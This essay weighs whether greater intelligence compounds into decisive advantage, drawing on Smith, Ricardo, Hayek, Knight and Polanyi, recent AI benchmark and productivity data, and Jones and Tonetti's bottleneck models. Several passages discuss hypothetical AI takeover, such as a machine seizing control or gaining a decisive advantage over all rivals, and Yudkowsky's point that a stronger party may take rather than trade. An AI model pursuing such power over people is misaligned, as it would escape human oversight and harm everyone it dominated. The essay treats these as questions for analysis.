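# How much intelligence is worth, and whether it compounds into decisive advantage

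## What is in dispute: intelligence, knowledge, judgement and power

Economists, historians and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how much difference extra intelligence makes. One school of thought goes back to the eighteenth-century economist Adam Smith and the twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek. Its members think societies grow rich and strong mainly because people specialise, know their own trades and places, and cooperate under rules that work. They think greater intelligence helps in much the same way as a better road or a larger furnace. The opposing school began among mathematicians and AI researchers in the second half of the twentieth century. Its members think intelligence can be used to find better ways of producing more intelligence, so whoever gets a little ahead may end up far ahead of everyone else.

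The disagreement matters in practice now that companies build machines that outdo most people at difficult reasoning. Forecasts of economic growth depend on it, as do estimates of how likely one company, state or machine is to come to dominate the others.

### Ability and what has to go with it

When a school's boiler fails on a January morning, the head teacher has to work out which rooms still have heat and which classes fit into them, which a quick reasoner can do sooner than a slow one. She also needs facts she can't work out by reasoning, such as that the church next door lends out its hall and that the last engineer left a valve half shut. She must decide whether to send 300 children home when nobody can reach some of the parents, without a rule that settles the question. Her decision counts only because staff and families accept that it is hers to make, and she also needs money to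 pay the engineer.

Solving the room puzzle takes cognitive capacity, the general ability to reason, learn and solve problems, apart from what a person or machine already knows or has permission to do. Knowing about the church hall and the valve is local knowledge, the knowledge that people on the spot have of particular circumstances of time and place. The school also needs some tacit knowledge, know-how that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. The caretaker can hear from the note of the pump that a bearing is wearing out, but could not say how. Deciding whether to send the children home takes practical judgement, the skill of deciding well in a particular situation when no rule or calculation settles the matter. Authority is the accepted right to decide for others, and resources are the money, tools, time and staff.

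Suppose the cleverest person in the country took over the school that morning. He would solve the room puzzle in a minute, but he would not know about the hall, the staff might not listen to him, and the boiler would stay cold until somebody paid for the part. He would be better placed after a year, because a quick learner picks up facts faster and may earn trust and money by using them well. Much of the dispute is about how far and how fast intelligence can be turned into knowledge, judgement, authority and resources.

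Hayek thought that the conversion fails for a whole economy, because the knowledge needed to run one never exists in a single mind and cannot be gathered into one. Economists call this the knowledge problem. People get round it by cooperating through institutions, which are rules, organisations and habits such as property, courts and firms. The head teacher's authority also comes from an institution, and she would not have it in a different school.

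### Why the definition matters

A common definition in AI research treats intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of situations. By this definition, heads of powerful states would be the most intelligent people alive, because they achieve more of their goals, over more of the world, than anyone else. Stalin would be one of the great geniuses of history. Yet hardly anyone who worries about superintelligent machines has in mind a machine with Stalin's qualities to a greater degree.

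If intelligence is defined as success in getting what one wants, then the claim that intelligence brings power is true by definition, and no evidence could count for or against it. Someone who starts from this broad definition and concludes that machines are gaining power because they are getting better at mathematics has changed the meaning of "intelligence" partway through the argument.

The broad definition still has some merit. People who fear that a machine will seize control care whether it gets its way, and charm, ambition and appetite for risk might be as effective as reasoning. Nothing rules out a machine with those traits. But the fear then needs evidence of those traits, and a high score in algebra is poor evidence of them.

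The narrower meaning, cognitive capacity alone, is therefore the useful one, because it leaves the strength of the link between intelligence and power as an empirical question. The fact that physicists do not run the world shows that the people at the top were not selected for reasoning ability above everything else. It does not show how much of that ability they needed to get there, and it is hard to imagine a head of state who could barely reason.

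### Three questions that people run together

Writers on both sides shift between three questions: what greater ability is worth to one person or firm, what it is worth to a whole economy, and whether it wins a contest between rivals. The answers to these questions can differ widely.

Wages and profits can overstate or understate what ability does for everyone else. Suppose two trading firms use programs to look for the same small mispricings, worth $1 million a year in total. The firm with the slightly faster program takes nearly all of it. Its extra ingenuity is worth almost $1 million a year to the firm but close to nothing to the economy, since the other firm would have corrected each mispricing an instant later. By contrast, Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, while Britain as a whole grew rich from steam power.

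In contests, only relative strength counts. A slightly better chess player will usually win a long match because both players start each game with the same pieces, but a country with slightly better generals can still lose to one with more steel. The compounding school fears a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals combined. A firm can make a fortune without coming close to such a lead. Power over people also rests largely on the authority they grant, so better reasoning does not necessarily bring more power.

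### Returns, complements and compounding

A repair company has four vans, and each can manage at most seven jobs a day, so the company can complete at most 28. It completes 20 with a poor dispatcher, 26 with a good one and 28 with a perfect one. The marginal return on an input is the extra output gained from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. Here, going from poor to good planning adds six jobs, but going from good to perfect adds only two because the vans reach their limit.

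Returns to reasoning can also fall because the world is partly unpredictable. The best possible guess at the roll of a fair die is right one time in six, however intelligent the guesser. Forecasters use the term "irreducible error" for the part of a forecast's error that no amount of reasoning on the available information can remove. How large that part is in medicine, business or war is an open question.

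If the repair company buys a fifth van, it adds five jobs under the poor dispatcher, whose vans average five jobs each, and seven under the perfect one. Planning and vans are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. A clerk and a route-planning program, by contrast, may be substitutes. If the company needs ten hours of planning a day and each hour of the program replaces an hour of the clerk's work, the company can do without the clerk.

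Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input replaces another. If machine reasoning becomes 10% cheaper relative to human labour and σ is 2, firms raise their use of it relative to labour by about 20%, and it takes a growing share of their spending. If σ is 0.5, they raise it by only about 5%, so its share of spending shrinks even though they use more of it. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and each is essential, so no amount of one makes up for having none of the other. An essential task that improves slowly is a weak link, which limits total output however much the other tasks improve.

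Compounding is growth in which each gain increases the ability to make the next. A machine that researches its own design might need twelve months to double its speed. If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the machine, now twice as fast, finishes the next in six months and the one after in three, and the whole endless series fits within two years. But the easy improvements may come first, so that later doublings take more work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes twelve months. If each takes three times as much, the second doubling takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven.

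Compounding alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability in which machines improve machines. Whether one occurs depends heavily on the return on research effort, r, which is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research on it doubles.

### Why the question presses now

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that in July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 6.3% of Tier 4 and most leading models solved none. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4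 Pro. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives 97.6% for that model, which was released in September 2026. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that draws on Epoch AI's data, lists a later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in first place and gives a top score of 100%. If the leaderboard copied the data accurately, Tier 4 can no longer measure further improvement.

The first and last scores in that climb come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* covers a corrected set of 43 problems, two of them public, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the amount of text a model may process on each problem increased tenfold in November 2025. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. That access doesn't seem to explain the gains, at least for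 GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems open to OpenAI and 55% of those that Epoch AI had held back. The changes to the test may have raised the later scores somewhat, but they probably don't explain a rise from three solved problems to 40.

Other measures of machine ability have moved less evenly. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, Astra scored 41.4% against 18.1% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the two models scored almost the same, at 61.2 and 60.9. There is also a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and settling open ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures and a budget of $300 for each, and accepted only proofs or disproofs that a computer can check. Astra settled two of the conjectures,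 or 3%, which is remarkable for a machine working alone but far below the 97.6% cited above.

By comparison, American productivity growth looks ordinary. Output per hour of work rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in the third quarter alone was stronger, at an annual rate of 3.6%. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, according to newmoney's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report on the same release. Growth has not sped up as AI models have improved, either. It fell from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

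In the release, labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, which The Tribune reports is the lowest since the series began in 1947. A fall would be expected if machines were replacing workers, but it could have other causes, and the cause can't be identified from this figure alone.

Employment figures are no easier to interpret. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) gives an average gain of 86,000 a month from January to October, against 9,700 a month in 2025, and the unemployment rate was 4%. That rate makes the job market look a little stronger than it was, since the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November, as IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*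 (2026) noted. Trade policy, retirements and tighter immigration all affect these numbers. In Hindustan Times' account, the clearest effect of AI so far is more building work, with data-centre construction running at a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October. But Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, expects companies' use of AI to help slow hiring in 2027.

The contrast between mathematics scores and national output does not prove anyone wrong, because the two measure different things, firms need time to reorganise around a new tool, and Astra appeared only in the last month of the quarter that the productivity figures cover. Still, anyone who had heard in 2024 that machines would soon solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems might reasonably have expected the economy to change more than it has.

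There are three main views on what explains the contrast and what comes next. On the classical and Hayekian view, wealth comes from specialisation and from knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no single reasoner, however able, can replace. On the bottleneck view, intelligence is valuable, but its effect depends on slower inputs such as experiments, machinery, energy and permission, so abundant reasoning raises output only as fast as those inputs allow. On the compounding view, the ordinary figures describe the early part of a curve, because machines that improve machines will in time loosen the bottlenecks too, and a modest lead could then become overwhelming.

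## The classical and Hayekian view: wealth comes from specialisation and dispersed knowledge

The first chapter of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), *Of the Division of Labor*, describes a small pin workshop he had seen. Ten men divided pin-making into about eighteen steps, such as drawing out the wire, straightening it and cutting it, with some men doing two or three steps each. They were poor and had mediocre machinery, but when they exerted themselves they made about twelve pounds of pins a day. That is about 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. Smith reckoned that one of them working alone, without training in the trade, could not have made twenty in a day and might not have made one.

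So each man produced at least 240 times as much as he would have on his own, though none of them had been born any cleverer. Smith's lone worker also lacked practice and tools, so dividing the work may not explain the whole gain. Smith's figures for nails help to isolate the effect of practice, because a nail-maker in his day did every step himself, from blowing the bellows to shaping the head. A smith who had never made nails could turn out 200 or 300 a day, whereas boys who had never followed any other trade made over 2,300. Practice alone seems to have raised output about eight to twelve times. If it did as much for pin-makers, then dividing the work and using machines together raised output at least another twenty to thirty times. Smith had some of these figures at second hand, so this is a rough estimate, but it is hard to imagine gaining as much by picking ten naturally gifted men.

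Smith thought that the division of labour also led to the invention of many machines, because a man who spends all day on one operation looks for an easier way to do it. He told of a boy who tied a string to the valve of a steam engine so that he could go and play. Edwin Cannan, who edited the book in 1904, called the story largely mythical. Other inventions came from "philosophers", by which Smith meant people whose trade is to observe everything and make nothing. He thought that they specialise too, and get more done as a result.

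In Smith's account, nobody designed this division of labour. People like to barter, and anyone who can sell what he doesn't need has a reason to stick to one line of work. Even a day-labourer's woollen coat took the work of shepherds, dyers and weavers, of the sailors who fetched the dyes, and of the miners and smelters who produced the metal for the shears. Probably none of them could have made the coat alone.

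### The philosopher and the street porter

In the next chapter, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, Smith argued that people differ less in natural talent than they appear to, and that these apparent differences are more often an effect of the division of labour than its cause. He wrote that a philosopher and a street porter were perhaps very much alike until the age of six or eight, and then grew apart because they went into different work.

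Adam Smith argued that a mastiff differs by nature from a greyhound far more than a philosopher does from a porter. But the greyhound gets no benefit from the mastiff's strength, because dogs do not trade. People do, so the porter can benefit from the philosopher's thinking and the philosopher from the porter's strength.

In *The "Vanity of the Philosopher"* (2005), the historians of economics Sandra Peart and David Levy built a general principle on this chapter, which they call analytical egalitarianism. *Economists, Race, and Racism* (2020) defines it as the presumption that humans have the same capacity for language and trade, so that incentives, luck and history explain why their lives turn out differently. Peart and Levy write that when later economists gave up this presumption, some concluded that experts should choose for people they considered inferior, and a number of them supported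 forced sterilisation.

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Levy's at George Mason University, disagreed. In *Baffled by "Analytical Egalitarianism"* he cited studies of twins and adopted children, which he thinks show that genes explain a good deal of human variation, though he conceded that Smith had only called nature less important than upbringing. Hoover (2008), in *The vanity of the economist*, complained that Peart and Levy's egalitarianism is "assumed, not proved", and that they treat equality sometimes as a working assumption and sometimes as a fact. Peart's defence, which Caplan quoted on Econlib (2006), concerns the theorist's motives, since a scholar who decides which people belong to the better class may gain money or applause from the verdict. That is a good reason to be suspicious when philosophers rank philosophers highly, but it isn't evidence about how much talents differ, and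 on that point Caplan and Hoover have the stronger argument.

Smith's case for specialisation doesn't need people to be equal in talent. Cannan noted that Smith had partly ignored and partly denied one advantage of specialisation, that it lets people do the work nature has fitted them for. If talents differ more than Smith believed, exchange is worth more.

A more serious difficulty is that Smith was comparing humans with humans. The porter and the philosopher can both talk, bargain and learn a trade. Smith thought the habit of bartering probably came from "the faculties of reason and speech", so on his account the wealth of nations depends on a level of intelligence that no other animal has reached. Small differences above that level may matter little, but his chapters contain no evidence about a machine as far above the philosopher in intelligence as the philosopher is above the greyhound.

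### Trade between unequals

The English economist David Ricardo showed that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. In an example from *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Portugal can make its cloth with 90 men, while England needs 100. Portugal still does better to have those men make wine, where its lead is larger, and buy the cloth from England.

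Ricardo gave a smaller version in a footnote about two men who both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth in hats and by a third in shoes. Suppose the less able man makes five hats or three pairs of shoes in a week, and the abler man six hats or four pairs. If each spends half of a twelve-week period on hats and half on shoes, together they make 66 hats and 42 pairs of shoes. If instead the less able man makes only hats, he makes 60. The abler man can then make six hats in one week and 44 pairs of shoes in the other eleven. Together they have as many hats as before and two more pairs of shoes. If the less able man sells 30 of his hats for 19 pairs, each man ends up with as many hats as before and one extra pair of shoes.

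Both men gain from the trade because the abler man gives up two-thirds of a pair of shoes for each hat he makes, while the other man gives up only three-fifths. If the abler man were a hundred times faster at making both goods, these fractions would stay the same and he would still gain by buying hats, but the gain would hardly matter to him. The two men together would still be only two pairs better off, because the less able man would have no more time to offer, and the abler man could make 400 pairs in a week.

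Ricardo's result doesn't guarantee the less able man a wage he can live on, either. In the example the abler man's time is scarce, because there is only one of him. If any firm could instead copy a machine that makes 500 hats a week and costs $50 a week to run, competition would push the price of a hat towards ten cents, and a hatter who makes five a week would earn fifty cents. He could look for other work, but he would be no better off if machines did that just as cheaply. An Econlib essay on AI and comparative advantage cites a model by Restrepo (2025) in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce human skills. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that average wages rose through two centuries of automation, but argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do whatever people can, might still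 push them below what a person needs to survive.

The stronger side must also prefer trading to taking. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent machines, on this point. He writes that Ricardo's law didn't protect Native Americans from Europeans who wanted their land, because the Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land was.

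### The man of system

Ricardo's two men know what they can make and what they want. A government that wished to arrange the work of a whole nation would have to find this out about everybody, and Smith distrusted people who thought they could do it. In a passage he added to the sixth edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1790), he described "the man of system", who is so taken with his own plan of government that he can't accept the smallest departure from it. He imagines he can arrange people as a hand arranges chess pieces, and forgets that in society each piece "has a principle of motion of its own". Society runs smoothly if people already want to go the way he pushes them, and falls into disorder if they don't. Smith preferred a reformer who relies on persuasion and settles for the best laws that people can bear, as Solon did in Athens.

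Smith objected more to planners' conceit and use of force than to any lack of intelligence. A planner who learned how people wanted to act would escape his criticism. In the twentieth century, the Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made a different argument, which applied to all planners, including modest and well-meaning ones.

### Planning without prices

In 1920, when socialists had just taken power in Russia, Mises asked in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* how a state that owned every factory, mine and field would decide whether to build a railway. The planners might know that the line would use 20,000 tonnes of steel and five million hours of labour, and how much coal and carting it would save each year, but they could not subtract steel from coal. A private company would compare the two in money, using the prices of steel, coal and labour. But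 those prices come from owners buying and selling, and no one sells steel when the state owns everything. Mises concluded that the planners would be guessing. He thought more intelligence would not help them, because they would still have no common unit for comparing what the railway used with what it saved.

That conclusion was too strong. In 1908, the Italian economist Enrico Barone had shown that the problem of a planned economy can be written as a large set of equations, much like those for a market, whose solution includes a value for every good. In principle, someone who knew every production technique and every want could calculate these values.

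In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37), the Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange proposed a more practical method. His planning board announces a price for each material and machine instead of solving equations. It tells factory managers to use the cheapest combination of inputs at those prices and to expand production until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for. Suppose that at the announced price factories order 12,000 tonnes of copper and the mines produce 10,000. The board raises the price, factories order less, the mines produce more, and after a few corrections orders match output. Lange claimed that the board would find the right prices sooner than a market does because it can see the whole economy at once.

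This is a good reply to Mises because the board needs hardly any intelligence; it only has to notice shortages. Hayek objected that a board would have to set prices for an enormous number of goods, many of them made to order for one customer, and would revise them at intervals while conditions changed every day. Lange had also told the managers to use the cheapest method without explaining how they would discover it when no rival was trying to undercut them.

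### Tin and half-empty ships

Hayek answered more fully in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), where he asked who would have the information that Barone's equations take for granted. Much of it, he thought, belongs to people such as the shipper who fills half-empty cargo ships, or the estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. It never reaches a statistical office in usable form, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the shipper and the agent make their living from those differences.

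Hayek's best-known example is tin. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. The price rises in both cases. A canning firm that doesn't know which has happened uses less tin, perhaps by switching to glass jars. Glassmakers then need more materials, and their suppliers adjust in turn. Thousands of people end up economising on tin, although hardly any of them know why it became scarce.

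Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, lists two further conditions of Hayek's argument. Circumstances keep changing, so a planner who collected all the knowledge might still act on it too late. And prices coordinate people only where there is competition and secure property, so the argument depends on institutions as well as on information. Gogoll writes about software companies, where knowledge is just as scattered but no price connects the people who have it. For example, a developer may know that the system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it but think of this as a technical detail, while her manager, who would see a privacy problem, doesn't know about it.

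Companies are also a difficulty for Hayek. Inside a large firm, managers allocate people and machines by instruction, and some firms have more staff than a small country has workers. The economist Herbert Simon, whom Gogoll cites, thought that modern economies are better described as economies of organisations than as markets. So central planning does work on quite a large scale. Hayek's defenders can answer that firms plan with the help of prices set outside them, and go bankrupt if they plan badly. That is true, so we can infer little from the case against planning an entire economy about how large or capable one firm could become.

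### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Hayek went further in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, arguing that competition uncovers facts that no one would otherwise have known. He compared it to a race or an examination, which nobody would bother to hold if the result were known in advance. Businesses compete partly to find out what customers want and what it costs to supply, which nobody knows before they try. Hayek admitted that this makes it impossible to check in a particular case how many facts competition missed. He thought the most one could show was that societies which rely on competition do better on the whole than those which don't.

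The knowledge problem consists of three separate claims, which a street of restaurants can illustrate. The first is that some knowledge is scattered among different people. The fishmonger knows what came in this morning, and the landlord knows which lease is about to end. The second is that some knowledge is tacit. The cook can tell that a sauce is about to split but could not write down how. The third is that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone tries something. Even the neighbours don't know whether they would support a Peruvian restaurant until one opens and they have tried the food.

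The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of ignorance may do nothing for another. Planners can now use telephones and sensors to collect much of the scattered knowledge that they would have had to wait for in paper returns in 1945. Asking the cook more questions won't extract what he can't put into words, although an apprentice who works beside him for a year may pick it up. Somebody has to rent premises and open the Peruvian restaurant to learn whether people will eat there. A clever investor can improve the odds by studying similar neighbourhoods, and people's choices are often easy to predict. So the claim that the knowledge does not exist until people choose is strongest for things that are really new, and much weaker for the thousandth branch of a coffee chain.

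### Judgement without rules

The head teacher with the broken boiler might have had every available fact and still not known whether to send the children home. Several writers who shared some of Hayek's doubts about planning tried to explain what such decisions require.

Frank Knight, an American economist, distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne producer faces risk. He doesn't know which bottles will burst, but a steady share of them do over the years, so he treats the loss as an ordinary cost. A man deciding whether to start a new kind of business faces uncertainty, because he has no run of similar cases from which to work out the odds and has to use judgement. In Knight's theory, profit is the return to people who bear uncertainty and turn out to be right. Much of their judgement is about other people, since the head of a firm mostly chooses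 who will decide. Luck can play a part in Knight's account, because a few of many reckless founders will succeed and look wise afterwards. Intelligence can too, because a better reasoner may notice that a case which looks unique resembles others.

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought that clever people habitually overlook practical knowledge. In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947) he distinguished this knowledge, which exists only in use, from technical knowledge, which can be written down as rules. A cookery book contains technical knowledge, but nobody becomes a good cook by memorising one. Oakeshott's "rationalist" recognises only technical knowledge, and so feels ready to redesign a constitution he has never worked with.

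Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the idea its usual name, tacit knowledge. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright, which relates the curve of each small turn to the angle of tilt and the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling. Polanyi had also watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary. It failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine was running well in Germany, because its owners lacked the German workers' know-how.

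These examples show that tacit knowledge is an obstacle for someone who can only read and calculate. It is much less of an obstacle for anyone who can watch, try and fail repeatedly, which is how cooks learn to cook and how children learn to ride a bicycle in a few days. Whether machines can learn this way well enough is an empirical question.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described what happens when governments ignore such knowledge. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which officials could count and cut easily. The first crop did very well, but later ones did badly because tidying the forest had removed much of what kept the soil healthy. In the 1970s the government of Tanzania moved millions of people into planned villages, often away from land whose soils and rains they understood.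 Scott calls the practical knowledge that such planners lack *metis*, a Greek word for cunning.

But his cases don't isolate ignorance as the cause. Scott himself says the worst disasters also needed an authoritarian state and a population too weak to resist. The Tanzanian farmers could have told the officials much about the land, but the officials had the power to ignore them. Scott also chose schemes that failed, and a fair count would have to include expert-planned successes such as London's sewers and the eradication of smallpox.

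### Cowen and Ball on artificial intelligence

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, grew up reading Hayek and Polanyi. In *Austrian economics and AI scaling*, a November 2024 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he applied their ideas to "scaling laws", the regular improvement of AI models as developers add data and computing power. He had never been much impressed by forecasts based on these laws. He wrote that knowledge is about how the parts of a system fit together, and that it is lumpy and has no single scale, so it makes little sense to call something "3x smarter" than before. He also cited Matt Clifford's remark that most organisations have no "AI-shaped hole", meaning that people will have to find or create the places where AI fits. He was still optimistic about AI, and the ambitious people, money and fierce rivalry the field was attracting reminded him of Renaissance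 Florence.

GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains from one test to another fit Cowen's description well. But a difference in intelligence can be enormous even if nobody can quantify it. For example, humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, although nobody can say how many times more intelligent humans are.

In January of that year, Cowen had faced a harder objection from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in a conversation that Joy, an economist, quotes on the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Cowen doubted that one could "turn up the dial on smarts" until a model united general relativity with quantum mechanics, and he called this a Hayekian point. Patel used Hayek's own idea to reply that billions of copies of a model, each with its own tacit knowledge and all talking to one another, might form a decentralised order more powerful than anyone expects. Cowen agreed that it would be "highly productive",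 and said that nobody yet understands what tacit knowledge means for an AI.

Hayek's argument does not rebut this objection. He showed why it is hard to gather knowledge into one mind, but Patel's machines would not need to do that. They could leave knowledge dispersed, specialise and respond to prices as people do. Hayek's argument against a single planner therefore does not apply to many able agents, nor does it show how ordinary people would fare in a market full of abler traders.

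The argument still has some force against a single machine that tried to run everything. A reader of the newsletter From the New World pointed out that everyone else would have AI too. Their inventions and plans would be more varied and harder to predict, so the economy would become harder to plan as the planner improved.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in early 2024 that people who fear AI overrate intelligence, and suggested that this is an understandable bias in clever people. Smith had said much the same about the vanity of the philosopher. Machines already beat everyone at the board game Go, but Ball said that Go, unlike life, has fixed rules and lets players see the whole board. He argued that a superintelligent machine out in the world would face the same imperfect information, uncertain future and scarce resources as any human genius,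 and concluded that the knowledge problem will persist.

Ball's claim in that essay that language models could describe plans but not carry them out is no longer true of the best ones. His remark about bias doesn't settle much, since one could as easily suspect economists of overrating markets. His contrast with Go is better, but the limits he lists apply to everyone, and in a contest it is enough to know more than the others. A good poker player can't see the other players' cards but still tends to win over a long evening.

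Ball's answer to this was that people would notice a machine gathering power and would have AI of their own to use against it. The only disaster he found remotely plausible was a central institution keeping powerful AI to itself. His confidence therefore depends more on intelligence staying in many hands than on its being worth little.

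## The bottleneck view: intelligence is one input among several

Even if machines acquired all the local knowledge and practical judgement that Hayek and Oakeshott thought planners lacked, many economists would still expect only a moderate rise in growth, because most products need physical work, materials and permission as well as thought. Charles Jones of Stanford University is a leading proponent of this view, though he expects more from AI than many of his colleagues do. In a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he said AI was likely to be the most transformative technology of our lifetime. But he also pointed out that he carries about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as a computer had in the early 1970s, yet average American income still grows at about 2% a year, as it has since the nineteenth century.

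The bottleneck view comes partly from the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened because cold weather had made a few rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts how the accident helped inspire economist Michael Kremer's theory of production, in which one bad part can ruin the value of many good ones. Jones's weak links work in much the same way.

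### What free intelligence would be worth

A short derivation shows how much a weak link can hold back. Let A be the output of the tasks that AI takes over, B the output of all other tasks, and Y the economy's total output. Economists often connect the three with an equation in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant:

Y^(−k) = aA^(−k) + bB^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

The weights a and b reflect how important each set of tasks is. When σ is below 1, k is positive, so A^(−k) shrinks as A grows. If AI makes its tasks free and unlimited, A becomes infinite and its term falls to zero, leaving only the term for B, so Y stays finite.

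How far Y rises depends on how large the missing term was. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of total spending, because buyers pay for a task according to what its last unit adds. Call the share spent on AI's tasks s. The term for B was then 1 − s of the old sum and is now the whole of the new one. Raising both sides to the power −1/k gives

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

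In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this result to software, which accounts for about 2% of American output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. If AI provided unlimited free labor for tasks that make up 30% of spending, output would rise by 43%. With σ at 0.8 and the same 30% share, output would rise to 4.2 times its original level.

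The formula holds all other inputs fixed, including the people and machines that AI makes redundant. Suppose a building firm has three planners and seven builders, and nothing can make up for a shortage of building, so σ is zero. Perfect planning software adds no houses if the planners then sit idle. If they learn to build, the firm has ten builders instead of seven and puts up 43% more houses. In general, if all the freed labour and capital moves to the remaining tasks and works equally well there, B rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the total gain becomes (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

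| σ | s = 2%, freed inputs idle | s = 2%, freed inputs move | s = 30%, freed inputs idle | s = 30%, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

A redundant accountant needs time to become a good nurse, so the true gain would probably start near the "idle" figure and move towards the other figure over some years. For software the choice hardly matters, since every figure is small. For tasks that make up 30% of the economy, the results range from a 17% gain to an almost sixfold increase, so the bottleneck view needs an argument for a low σ.

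Nobody has measured σ for tasks directly. Economists have measured how easily firms replace labour with capital, and Jones and Tonetti cite a review that favours a value of 0.3, along with two recent papers whose estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these figures, because a firm that replaces labour with capital is partly handing whole tasks over to machines, which is easier than doing without a task. They settle on 0.3. At that value, output would rise by 19% if AI did half of all the work that people do (worth about a third of total output) for free. The gain would be 50% at a σ of 0.5 and about 160% at 0.7, and both values are within the range of the studies they cite.

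Their best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. If σ is below 1, computers' share of spending should shrink as they get cheaper. The share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. In the late 1990s, however, the share rose from 3.7%, which suggests that spending on a cheap input can grow faster than other spending for years while firms are still finding uses for it, as may be happening with AI now.

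### Automation since 1950

The formula describes a single leap to free intelligence. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti also studied how automation affected growth in the past, when it came a few tasks at a time. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when their cost falls to that of people, so the switch itself saves nothing. A farmer who replaces hand threshers with a combine harvester at equal cost is no better off that year, but he gains in every later year because combines, unlike hand threshers, keep improving.

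Jones and Tonetti used official figures for output, labour and capital in American private business from 1950 to 2023. There were no figures for the share of tasks that had been automated, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the literature and writes reports, to list essential tasks and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. It estimated that the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

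They also had to assume that the tasks being automated at any given time use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people keep. They defend this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work which is hard for people is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Machines took over long calculations early, work that had once kept rooms full of clerks busy. Walking across a cluttered room is still difficult for machines, though it takes a person almost no effort.

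On these assumptions, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, meaning the growth that extra labour and capital can't account for, would have been lost, leaving an average of about 0.2% a year instead of 1.2%.

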